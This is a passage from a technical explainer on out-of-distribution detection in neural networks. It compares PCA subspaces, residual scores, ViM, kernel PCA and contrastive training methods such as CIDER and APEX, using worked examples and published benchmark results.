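3. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along them.
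4. Keep the first q eigenvectors, the principal components, as the columns of a matrix U.
5. Compress any activation to z = Uᵀ(h − μ).

The best reconstruction of h from z is μ + Uz, and the residual is the difference between h and this reconstruction. No other linear subspace of q dimensions gives a smaller average squared residual on the ID data. Developers often choose q by the share of total variance that the first q components explain. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for finding defects using a few normal images as reference, sets a high threshold on that share to drop only minor noise.

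*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) measured how many dimensions the activations occupy at three layers of a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. Of the three, the layer closest to the output produced 512 numbers per image, but its activations spanned only 85 dimensions, and 29 components held 99.5% of the variance. To reach 99.5%, one of the earlier layers needed 239 of its 256 dimensions and the other needed 463 of its 512. A developer who reads an intermediate layer should therefore measure the variances before assuming that a short vector will be enough.

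Compression does not always improve detection, even when a few components hold nearly all the variance. With house numbers as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score on the outermost layer's full activations had an AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 95.0% for Gaussian models fitted after PCA with a separate covariance for each class.

### Anomalies in the directions that PCA drops

PCA ranks directions by the variance of the ID data, but a detector needs the directions in which OOD inputs deviate by many ID standard deviations, and these can be the ones PCA ranks lowest.

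Suppose that ID activations have variances of 100, 4 and 0.04 in three directions. The first two account for 99.96% of the total variance, so PCA with almost any variance threshold drops the third. If an input deviates from the mean by 2 in the third direction alone, that is 10 standard deviations, and it contributes 2²/0.04 = 100 to the Mahalanobis score of the full vector. After compression, the input is at the mean and scores 0. No score computed from the compressed vector z can detect this deviation, because adding any vector from the discarded directions to an activation leaves z unchanged.

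*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) uses this property. When the leading components explain nearly all of a machine's normal variation, the Mahalanobis distance rises most steeply for deviations in the remaining components. In this setting, the high-variance directions describe ordinary operation, and a fault shows up as a break in relationships that normally hold.

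Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the same in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a simple classifier on different subsets of the principal components of the network's 512-dimensional activations. Its accuracy was 94.1% with the first nine components, as high as with all 512, and 20.5% with the other 503, where guessing would give 10%. One would expect this of a well-trained network, because ten class means fit in nine dimensions.

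The nine components were not needed for detection. With house numbers as OOD inputs and a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% both on all components and on the last 503 alone. Kamoi and Kobayashi also ran the test on deviations from the class means. There, the score reached 88.1% on the nine directions of largest variance, slightly below plain Euclidean distance at 89.3%, and 94.1% on the remaining 503. A developer who used classification accuracy to choose the length of z would have kept the nine directions and discarded the 503 that were more useful for detection.

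This result comes from one network and one far-OOD dataset, but Rippel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on subtler anomalies. They used networks trained on ImageNet to find defective products in photographs, fitting a Gaussian to images of intact ones. At the best layer, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 96.7%, against 82.9% for Euclidean distance. The components with the least variance in intact products were the most useful for detecting defects. A detector that kept only the high-variance components raised fewer false alarms but missed more defects. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead uses a "negated" PCA that keeps the components with the smallest variance, on the grounds that defects are subtle.

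Keeping the directions of smallest variance instead, as negated PCA does, is no safer in general. On Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, it would have discarded the evidence, which lay in the directions of largest variance. The variance of the ID data along a direction indicates how well that direction describes familiar inputs, but these experiments differ on whether unfamiliar inputs stand out in the high-variance directions or elsewhere.

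### The residual as a second signal

A detector that uses PCA can still use the residual, the part of the activation that PCA discards. The residual's length can serve as a score because an activation far from the ID subspace has a large residual even if its compressed vector z looks ordinary. In the three-direction example, the anomalous input has a residual of length 2, while ID inputs typically have residuals of length 0.2.

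But an input that deviates by 50, or five standard deviations, along the first direction has no residual. The residual also ignores the classes, so a point midway between two clusters in the kept subspace would pass as in-distribution. The two scores fail on different inputs, which is a reason to combine them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the residual with the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that the final layer computes before turning them into probabilities. That layer is usually another linear map to fewer dimensions, and any part of the activation that it sends to zero cannot affect the logits. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the missing information as an extra class:

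1. Move the origin of the activation space to the point at which the logits vanish, as nearly as the final layer allows.
2. Find the principal subspace of the ID activations around this origin, and compute the length of the residual, ‖r‖.
3. Multiply ‖r‖ by a constant α, chosen so that on the training data the result has the same average as the largest logit.
4. Treat α‖r‖ as the logit of an additional "unknown" class and compute that class's probability.

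The probability ranks inputs in the same order as the simpler expression

α‖r‖ − ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the logit of class i. The second term on its own, with its minus sign, is an established detector known as the energy score. A large residual raises the ViM score, and confident class scores lower it.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of OOD images. The table gives results for BiT, a convolutional network, on the two sets where the residual did best and worst.

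| Score (AUROC, %) | Textures | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| Residual | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

The average residual length was 8.2 for textures but only 4.7 for plants and animals. A texture contains no object, and its activation lies outside the subspace that object photographs occupy. An unfamiliar species shares most of its features with the animals and plants in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM gains less when OOD inputs have small residuals. On iNaturalist, a detector that compares class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class scored 93.0%, better than ViM.

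On a vision transformer with more extensive pre-training, ViM averaged 96.2%, against 96.0% for Mahalanobis and 94.9% for energy. The combination was still the best, but the residual could add little. Wang and colleagues kept 512 of this network's 768 dimensions and 1,000 for BiT, and report that results changed little over a wide range of component counts. These subspaces are large, and the experiment does not support compressing to 64 numbers.

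### Curved data and kernel PCA

PCA can describe only flat subspaces. Suppose ID activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The variance is the same in both directions, so PCA keeps both, and every point has a residual of zero, even the origin, which is far from all ID points. Adding x² + y² as a third coordinate solves the problem. The ID points then all have a third coordinate of 1 and lie in a plane, while the origin has a third coordinate of 0 and therefore a residual of 1.

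Kernel PCA generalises this trick by applying a non-linear map Φ to each activation and running PCA on the results. The classical form uses a kernel function that gives the inner product of two mapped vectors without computing Φ itself. This requires a table with an entry for every pair of training examples, which for ImageNet's 1,281,167 images would occupy about 6.6 terabytes at 32 bits per entry.

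Ndiour and colleagues compared linear and kernel residuals on the CIFAR-10 network described above, again with house numbers as OOD inputs.

| Layer | Components for 99.5% of variance | Mahalanobis AUROC | PCA residual AUROC | Kernel PCA residual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 29 of 512 | 95.2% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Middle | 239 of 256 | 86.4% | 48.5% | 92.4% |
| Deepest | 463 of 512 | 94.6% | 77.2% | 98.5% |

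The linear residual worked well in the layer where the activations occupied few dimensions. In the middle layer it did no better than guessing, presumably because PCA left so few directions for a residual. The kernel version was useful in all three layers. But Ndiour and colleagues chose its settings, and the share of variance PCA kept, using a separate set of OOD images. A developer with only ID data might not find settings as good.

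*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) made kernel PCA practical for ImageNet by computing an explicit map. The method divides each activation by its length, as kNN does, then converts the result u into M numbers of the form √(2/M) cos(ω·u + b), with ω and b drawn at random. Inner products of these new vectors approximate a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between the two normalized activations. Ordinary PCA on the new vectors then gives a residual. With M = 4,096, the new vectors are twice as long as the ResNet-50's 2,048-number activations before PCA reduces them.

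On an ordinary ResNet-50, this score had an average FPR95 of 48.6% over four OOD sets, compared with 54.0% for kNN. Length normalisation followed by linear PCA gave 58.4%, so the random features were necessary to beat kNN. On a network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, both versions beat kNN, with 32.1% for the score with random features and 35.5% for linear PCA, against 38.5%. Much of the appeal of a learned subspace is that it replaces a million stored vectors with one matrix and one mean. The detector stored about 29 MiB and took 0.09 milliseconds per image, compared with about 20 GiB and 16 milliseconds for kNN.

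Fang and colleagues list manual kernel selection and careful tuning as a limitation, and report that a Gaussian kernel without length normalisation detects OOD inputs very poorly. Kernel PCA's advantage over linear PCA also shrinks when the residual is combined with another strong score. With ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, the kernel residual reached an average FPR95 of 17.7%, compared with 18.7% for a length-adjusted linear residual. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a follow-up with almost the same title, points out that the random features are chosen without regard to the data.

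ViM looks less effective in the same ImageNet tests. On the ResNet-50, it accepted 15% of texture images as ID but 84% of place images, and its average FPR95 was 61.8%. The test images may partly explain this, as Wang and colleagues had warned that a commonly used selection of scenes contains many that are indistinguishable from ID images.

### Subspace Nearest Neighbor

The methods so far find a subspace in an already trained network. Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), by Ghosal and colleagues, instead trains the network to rely on few dimensions for each class, because the features a classifier may need to recognise a dog, such as a tail and a nose, are irrelevant to other classes.

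In an ordinary classifier, the logit of class c is the sum of the products w_cj h_j, where h_j is the j-th number of the activation and w_cj is its weight for the class. SNN adds up only the s largest products. If there are four products, 3, −2, 1 and 4, the ordinary logit is 6. With s = 2, SNN keeps only 4 and 3, so the logit is 7. SNN selects the products separately for each class and each image, and usually leaves out numbers that count against the class. It trains with the usual classification loss. Since a weight changes only when its product is selected, the network learns to concentrate the evidence for each class in a few numbers.

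At test time, SNN does not use the selection and computes the ordinary kNN score from the whole length-normalised activation. It therefore stores full-dimensional vectors and saves no memory. Its subspaces shape the activations during training and are not a compression map in the sense used here.

Ghosal and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the gap between the average density that kNN estimates in ID regions and in OOD regions. For vectors of m dimensions, N stored examples and a true gap of Δ(m), they prove that

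estimated gap ≥ Δ(m) − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)).

The error term grows with the vector length m, but the true gap may shrink if m is too small for the vector to hold what separates ID from OOD inputs. A middle value of m should therefore work best.

But the bound is too loose to explain their results. With 50,000 training images and k = 20, the term (k/N)^(1/m) is 0.98 for their network's 342 dimensions and 0.91 for the 85 that SNN selects. The term would have to fall much further to matter, and the detector still measures distances in all 342 dimensions. A more likely explanation is that training with the selection changes which features the network learns.

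With CIFAR-100 as ID data and six OOD sets, SNN lowered the average FPR95 of kNN from 47.2% to 31.3% and raised AUROC from 85.3% to 90.8%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. On one set of scenes, FPR95 fell from 66.1% to 24.4%. With ResNet-50, the average FPR95 fell less, from 53.1% to 46.0%. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, about the same as the 50.6% for the energy score on an ordinary network.

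The Mahalanobis score benefited less consistently. Training with SNN cut its FPR95 from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10 but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100.

To test how the size of the subspace affects detection, Ghosal and colleagues trained networks that selected between 5% and 75% of the dimensions. All of them detected OOD images better than kNN on an ordinary network. Selecting 25% worked best and 5% was noticeably worse, as the theorem's trade-off would suggest. But the best share varied. Their tuning procedure, which used random-noise images in place of real OOD data, chose 5% for ResNet-50 and 35% for a larger network on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

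A further experiment kept the size at 25% and varied the selection rule. Random selection gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and selecting the smallest products gave 64.0%, worse than no selection. A random subspace thus gave roughly a third of SNN's improvement over kNN, and the rest depended on choosing numbers that help identify the class. This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the evidence in components nearly useless for classification. An important difference is that Kamoi and Kobayashi discarded directions from a finished network, while SNN altered the network and then kept every dimension.

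SNN is now mainly of historical interest. It requires training a classifier from scratch with labels, which few developers would do for a large pre-trained model. Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis score has also since outperformed the kNN baseline that SNN beat, on average across ImageNet networks. Much of the later work on subspaces leaves the network unchanged and tries to use the parts of the activation both inside and outside the subspace. Kernel PCA does so with a non-linear residual, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) multiplies the Mahalanobis distance inside a PCA subspace by the squared residual outside it.

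## Training the compressed space with contrastive losses

Contrastive training changes the network itself, often together with a small compression map on top of it, whereas PCA works on the activations of a finished network. The training moves the vectors of related inputs closer together and those of unrelated inputs further apart.

### The self-supervised and supervised losses

The self-supervised loss needs no class labels. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, use it for images. They take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each, for example by cropping it in two ways or changing its colours. The network turns the 2N copies into 2N vectors, each divided by its length. The loss for copy i is

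ℓ_i = −log [ exp(z_i·z_j / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ].

- z_i is the vector of copy i, called the anchor.
- z_j is the positive, the other copy of the same image.
- z_a runs over all copies except the anchor. Those that are not the positive are the negatives.
- z_i·z_j is the inner product. For vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them.
- τ is the temperature, a positive constant. A small τ magnifies differences between cosines.

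The loss is low when the anchor is much closer to its positive than to the negatives. For example, let τ = 0.5, with the anchor at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and two negatives at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are 0.8, 0 and −1, so the exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95, e^0 = 1 and e^−2 = 0.14. The loss is −log(4.95/6.09) = 0.206. Moving the positive onto the anchor lowers it to 0.143. Lowering it further requires moving negatives away from the anchor.

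The supervised loss uses class labels and treats every other input of the anchor's class as a positive. For a batch of M inputs, Zhou and colleagues define it as

L = −(1/M) Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ],

where P(i) is the set of other inputs in the batch with the same label as input i, and |P(i)| is their number. With a single positive, the term for each anchor is the same as in the self-supervised loss.

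Cho and colleagues print the formula with the logarithm outside the sum over positives, which changes the loss when an anchor has several positives. Suppose one positive coincides with the anchor, another is at right angles to it, and the only negative is opposite it at (−1, 0). With τ = 0.5, the loss above is 1.14 because the second positive is far from the anchor. With the logarithm outside the sum, the loss is 0.02 because one close positive can bring it near zero.

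The temperature determines how soon training stops improving the vectors. In the first example, lowering τ to 0.1 would reduce the loss from 0.206 to 0.0003, so moving the positive closer would barely reduce it further. Sehwag and colleagues trained a self-supervised network on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and used CIFAR-100 as OOD data. AUROC fell from 89.5% at τ = 0.5 to 85.5% at 0.1 and 66.7% at 0.001.

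### Shorter vectors, tighter classes and the projection head

Contrastive training can compress activations in two senses. A small network can map them to fewer dimensions, for example from 512 to 128, or the number of dimensions can stay the same while each class occupies a smaller region of the space. Zhou and colleagues do only the second when they fine-tune RoBERTa-large. Their detector still uses 1,024-dimensional vectors, so it saves no memory.

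Tighter classes help only if training moves OOD inputs toward the class means proportionally less than it moves in-distribution inputs. Suppose an OOD vector is 6 units from the nearest class mean, and training reduces that class's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 in every direction. If the OOD vector stays where it was, its Mahalanobis score rises from 36 to 144. If training halves every vector, the OOD vector ends up 3 units from the mean and its score is still 36. Neither loss has a term for OOD inputs, so only experiments can show which case is closer to what happens.

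Image networks usually produce shorter vectors with a projection head, a small neural network that takes the penultimate layer's activation as input. Training applies the loss to the head's output. After training, a developer can compute the OOD score from either that output or the penultimate layer's activation.

The head's output is shorter than the activation before it, and training has arranged the distances between inputs there. But the head may discard information that the loss doesn't need. For example, if the altered copies of an image differ in colour, a head that ignores colour will lower the self-supervised loss. A detector that scores the head's output may then miss an input whose only unusual feature is its colour, although the activation before the head may still contain that information. Sehwag and colleagues score before the head, while Cho and colleagues, whose head draws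 on every layer of BERT, score after it. A detector that scores before the head doesn't get a shorter vector. It uses the head only to shape the activations during training, much as SNN uses its subspaces.

### A margin loss for text classifiers

Zhou and colleagues brought supervised contrastive training to OOD detection for text. They were concerned that the supervised loss has almost no gradient once positives are sufficiently closer than negatives, and proposed a margin loss as an alternative. It uses the activation h of the marker token before the text, without dividing it by its length:

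L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ‖h_i − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n∈N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM)

N(i) is the set of inputs in the batch with a different label from input i, d is the number of coordinates and ξ is the margin. L_pos pulls each class together. L_neg pushes apart any two inputs of different classes whose squared distance is below ξ.

There is no good way to tune ξ without OOD data, so the paper sets it to the largest squared distance between two inputs of the same class in the batch. Suppose the activations are single numbers, with one class at 0 and 2 and the other at 3 and 4. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 1, so ξ = 4. Of the pairs from different classes, only 2 and 3 have a squared distance below ξ, so L_neg pushes them apart.

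This loss also stops pushing classes apart once they clear the margin, and the margin shrinks as the classes do. The pressure that remains comes from L_pos, which reaches zero only when each class has shrunk to a point. If all classes shrank to the same point, the whole margin loss would be zero. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by minimising it together with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss:

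L = L_ce + λ L_margin.

Cross-entropy keeps the classes distinguishable. They chose λ = 2 using only ID validation data.

Their ID datasets were two sets of film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), questions sorted by answer type (TREC-10), and posts from 20 newsgroups. For each, the OOD inputs came from the datasets for the other tasks and from four more datasets, two of sentence pairs for testing logical inference and two of English sentences from translation data. They did not treat the two film-review sets as OOD to each other. The table gives averages over the four ID datasets, with five training runs for each.

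| Score (AUROC / FPR95, %) | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 94.1 / 35.0 | 90.4 / 46.3 | 93.0 / 33.7 |
| Energy | 94.0 / 34.7 | 90.5 / 43.5 | 93.9 / 31.0 |
| Cosine to closest example | 98.2 / 9.7 | 97.7 / 13.0 | 99.0 / 3.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 / 7.3 | 98.3 / 10.5 | 99.5 / 1.7 |

Most of the improvement over using the highest class probability came from switching to the Mahalanobis score, before any contrastive training. The margin loss then cut FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, while the supervised contrastive loss made it worse. The margin loss helped most on SST2, where FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%, and least in absolute terms on IMDB, which had little room for improvement. On the newsgroup posts, FPR95 fell from 7.3% to 6.0%. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original value on every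 dataset.

The margin loss uses Euclidean distance and the supervised contrastive loss uses cosine, but this does not seem to explain the difference between their results, because a margin loss based on cosine distance still reached an FPR95 of 3.0% with the Mahalanobis score.

### The retest on withheld intents

Zhou and colleagues report "near-perfect" detection, which holds for inputs from other tasks. Performance was lower when they withheld a randomly chosen class of a dataset and used it as OOD data. With the Mahalanobis score, adding the margin loss raised AUROC only slightly, from 75.5% to 76.6% on TREC-10 and from 77.2% to 78.5% on the newsgroups. FPR95 on TREC-10 rose from 56.1% to 61.3%.

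Cho and colleagues later retested the method with BERT-base on two sets of customer requests, one from Larson and colleagues and the other Banking77, which covers 77 banking intents. The table compares the method with BERT fine-tuned using cross-entropy alone. The first three rows are far-OOD tests, and the last two are near-OOD tests with half the intents withheld.

| ID data and OOD data (FPR95, %) | Cosine: plain BERT | Cosine: Zhou's method | Mahalanobis: plain BERT | Mahalanobis: Zhou's method |
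|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson requests, Larson out-of-scope requests | 12.1 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Larson requests, Banking77 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| Larson requests, SNIPS | 27.1 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Larson requests, withheld intents | 39.0 | 36.1 | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| Banking77, withheld intents | 55.6 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 55.2 |

With the Mahalanobis score, the method achieved relative reductions in FPR95 of 18% to 39% in the far-OOD tests, 9% on the withheld Larson intents and 2% on the withheld Banking77 intents. With the cosine score, FPR95 on Banking77 improved by 2.7 points to 52.9%, but the standard deviation across runs was 4.1 points, so even this improvement may be due to chance.

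The difference between 1.7% and 52.9% is mostly due to the kind of OOD input. The smaller network accounts for some of it, since Zhou and colleagues' BERT-base averaged an FPR95 of 8.1% with the margin loss on the same far-OOD tests as RoBERTa-large. Cho and colleagues also averaged over tokens instead of using the marker token, but with the same network and pooling, their far-OOD results range from 8.4% to 19.2%. A film review differs from a translation sentence in subject, style and length, while a query from a withheld banking intent may share nearly all its words with one in the training data.

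Contrastive training can still help with withheld intents. In an ablation on Banking77, Cho and colleagues added a supervised contrastive loss to their baseline, and FPR95 with cosine scoring fell from 55.4% to 39.6%. Their training differs from that of Zhou and colleagues in several ways. For example, it uses altered copies of each request, made by translating the request into another language and back or by masking some of its words. These copies ensure that every anchor has a positive. Without them, about one post in five would have no partner from its own class in a random batch of 32 posts from 20 equally common newsgroups, which may partly explain why the supervised loss did so poorly for Zhou and colleagues.

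### Class prototypes and CIDER

A loss can compare each input with a prototype, a vector that represents its class, instead of comparing pairs of inputs. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this in a method called CIDER. A projection head outputs a 128-dimensional vector, which CIDER scales to length 1 to give z. Each class c has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1. Training minimises the sum of two losses.

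The compactness loss, averaged over the inputs, is

L_comp = −log [ exp(z·μ_y / τ) / Σ_c exp(z·μ_c / τ) ],

where y is the input's class. It pulls z towards its own prototype and away from the others. The dispersion loss pushes the C prototypes apart:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j / τ) ].

The total loss is L_dis + 2 L_comp, with τ = 0.1. After each batch, CIDER moves a prototype slightly towards the new vectors of its class and rescales it to length 1. This avoids recomputing the class mean over all training data.

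The compactness loss corresponds to a probability model in which the density of class c is proportional to exp(μ_c·z / τ). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Every class has the same spread, as in the shared-covariance model behind the Mahalanobis score.

Ming and colleagues argue that OOD inputs tend to lie between ID classes. If a network is trained on cats and dogs, an image of a fox may land between them, and moving the cat and dog prototypes apart leaves more room for it. They measured the angles on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther OOD inputs lie from their nearest prototype than ID inputs do.

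| Training loss | Angle between prototypes | Angle from input to own prototype | Separation of ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER made the classes only slightly tighter than the supervised contrastive loss did, so the better separation probably comes from the wider angles between prototypes. These angles had little room left to grow, since ten prototypes spread as evenly as possible are 96.4° apart.

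On CIFAR-100, training with CIDER instead of supervised contrastive training lowered the kNN score's average FPR95 across five far-OOD sets from 60.2% to 46.9%. With the Mahalanobis score, average FPR95 fell from 67.2% to 44.4%. AUROC with kNN improved by only 1.5 points, to 87.7%.

The CIFAR-100 evidence for Ming and colleagues' claim that dispersion is key to OOD detection depends heavily on one dataset. Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs, it raised AUROC from 85.8% to 96.3%, but on Places365, another set of scenes, it lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 73.4%. Without LSUN, the average over the other four sets fell by 0.2 points. A network trained with the dispersion loss alone had an AUROC of 54.1%, close to chance, and classified only 2% of the ID images correctly, because nothing tied the images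 to their prototypes.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

A single prototype represents a class poorly when members of the class form several groups, so PALM (2024) gives each class six. Peng, Zhou and colleagues trained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found that about 9% of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class (*Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). These pairs of classes included leopards and tigers, and roses and tulips.

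Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class:

1. Before training, it extracts a vector for every ID image with DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels.
2. For each class, it fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of components and chooses the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion. This criterion is (number of parameters) × ln(number of images) − 2 × (log-likelihood), so an extra component has to improve the fit enough to justify its parameters.
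3. It trains the network and a 128-number projection head with that many prototypes per class. One loss pulls images towards the prototypes of their class, and another brings prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
4. At test time, it discards the head's output and computes a class-wise Mahalanobis distance from the activation h before the head. It then adjusts the distance for the quality of the prototypes.

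The OOD score is

S(h) = the minimum over c of D_c(h) / (1 + α Conf(c)), with Conf(c) = τ_q ln Σ_k exp(Q_k / τ_q).

Q_k is high if prototype k is close to the images assigned to it and far from the prototypes of other classes. The constant α controls the strength of the adjustment, and τ_q controls the weight of the best prototypes. A class with high confidence Conf(c) accepts inputs from farther away. But a class with K prototypes of equal quality Q has confidence Q + τ_q ln K, so classes with more prototypes accept inputs from farther away even if their prototypes are no better.

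| Method (CIFAR-100 as ID data, %) | Prototypes per class | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, kNN | none | 60.2 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| CIDER | 1 | 47.0 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| PALM | 6 | 33.4 | 66.5 | 79.8 |
| APEX | varies | 29.3 | 63.3 | 81.0 |

CIDER's wider angles help little on near-OOD images, where its AUROC is lower than that of ordinary supervised contrastive training. APEX does better but still accepts 63% of these images as in-distribution.

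Peng and colleagues report an average far-OOD FPR95 of 29.3% for APEX, although the five values in the same table average 27.7%. Either average is better than PALM's. The reason for the improvement is less clear. When they kept the same set of prototype counts but assigned them to the wrong classes, FPR95 without the final adjustment rose only from 30.1% to 30.8%, a change smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs. Matching the prototype count to the class removed the remaining collisions between prototypes but made little difference to detection.

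Peng and colleagues also report that their scoring rule lowers CIDER's FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4%. Much of this reduction may come from replacing kNN with a Mahalanobis distance, since Ming and colleagues had already obtained 44.4% for CIDER with the plain Mahalanobis score.

### Training without labels

Sehwag and colleagues train a ResNet-50 with the self-supervised loss and fit one Gaussian to all the ID activations before the projection head, so neither step needs labels. Trained on CIFAR-10, this detector reached an AUROC of 99.6% on images of house numbers and 90.6% on CIFAR-100. A supervised network with the same training budget and the Mahalanobis score matched both values. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input, reached 2.5% on the house numbers with reconstruction error as the score, because it reconstructed them better than the images it had trained on.

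The label-free detector is less reliable on some other data. Its AUROC was 45.2%, worse than chance, at separating ImageNet (ID) from ImageNet-O (OOD), a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The supervised network scored 75.5%. Using labels in the contrastive loss raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 90.6% to 93.4%.

Sehwag and colleagues also tested adding a few OOD examples. They fitted a second Gaussian to five images from each OOD class and subtracted its Mahalanobis distance from that of the ID Gaussian. To compensate for the small number of images, they used altered copies and shrinkage. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. However, the examples came from the same source as the OOD test images, and developers can rarely obtain such examples.

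### Training with auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers are OOD examples that developers use in training in the hope that the network will learn to separate other OOD inputs too. Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add them to supervised contrastive training in two places. After the projection head, a loss pushes each outlier away from the ID vectors in the batch:

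L_out = log Σ_j exp(z_out·z_j / τ),

where j runs over the ID inputs. There is no term that pulls outliers together, because they may have nothing in common. A similar loss pushes the activations of outliers before the head away from the class prototypes. The OOD score is the cosine to the closest prototype, with its sign reversed, and also uses the activation before the head.

Their real outliers were photographs of textures. They also made synthetic outliers by mixing, in roughly equal parts, the activation of an ID image with the most similar activation from another class. This places the synthetic outliers between the classes, where Ming and colleagues expect OOD inputs to lie, and requires no extra data.

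Texture photographs were also one of the ten OOD test sets, which favours the real outliers. The table therefore includes the average over the other nine sets, calculated from the published results.

| Average FPR95, % | No outliers | Real outliers | Synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all ten sets | 14.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, without textures | 14.5 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, all ten sets | 55.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
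| CIFAR-100, without textures | 54.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 |

Without the texture set, real outliers are barely better than synthetic ones, so a developer can get most of the benefit from ID data alone. The benefit is also modest. In a separate CIFAR-100 comparison with shorter training and six test sets, real outliers gave an FPR95 of 61.9%, compared with 62.2% for supervised contrastive training with the Mahalanobis score and no outliers.

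On near-OOD images, the effect of the outliers depended on the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, real outliers reduced FPR95 from 41.0% to 36.4%, and synthetic ones to 36.0%. With the datasets swapped, real outliers raised FPR95 from 83.5% to 84.7%, and synthetic ones to 84.1%. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier did better than all three, at 76.8%.

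## What class labels keep in the compressed space and what they discard

The training labels affect which differences between inputs the compressed space keeps. Suppose all of a bank's in-distribution requests are in English and concern either cards or transfers, and two numbers describe each request. The topic coordinate averages −1 for cards and 1 for transfers, and the language coordinate averages 0 for English and 1 for French. Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1.

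A French request about a lost card lies at (−1, 1), and an English request about a mortgage lies at (0, 0). Both are OOD, and their class-wise Mahalanobis scores depend on which coordinates the compression keeps.

| Compressed space | Average ID request | French request about a card | English request about a mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Language only | 1 | 100 | 0 |
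| Both | 2 | 100 | 100 |

A network trained on topic labels does not need to keep the language coordinate, which is the same for both classes. A network trained without labels, for example to fill in missing words in texts in many languages, has to identify the language and may place all English banking requests close together.

### Label blindness

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* gives conditions under which a space trained without labels cannot be used to detect new classes at all, a failure called label blindness. Its theorem has four premises and uses mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

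1. An input x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, so I(x₁; x₂) = 0.
2. The correct output of the training task, y₁, depends only on x₁.
3. The class label y₂ depends only on x₂, and the developer selects the ID data by keeping some values of y₂.
4. Training finds a vector z that holds everything needed for y₁ and as little else as possible. Among such vectors, it minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁), where β is a positive constant.

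In photographs of faces, x₁ might be the shape of the face and x₂ its expression. A model trained to match two altered copies of one photograph may need only the shape of the face.

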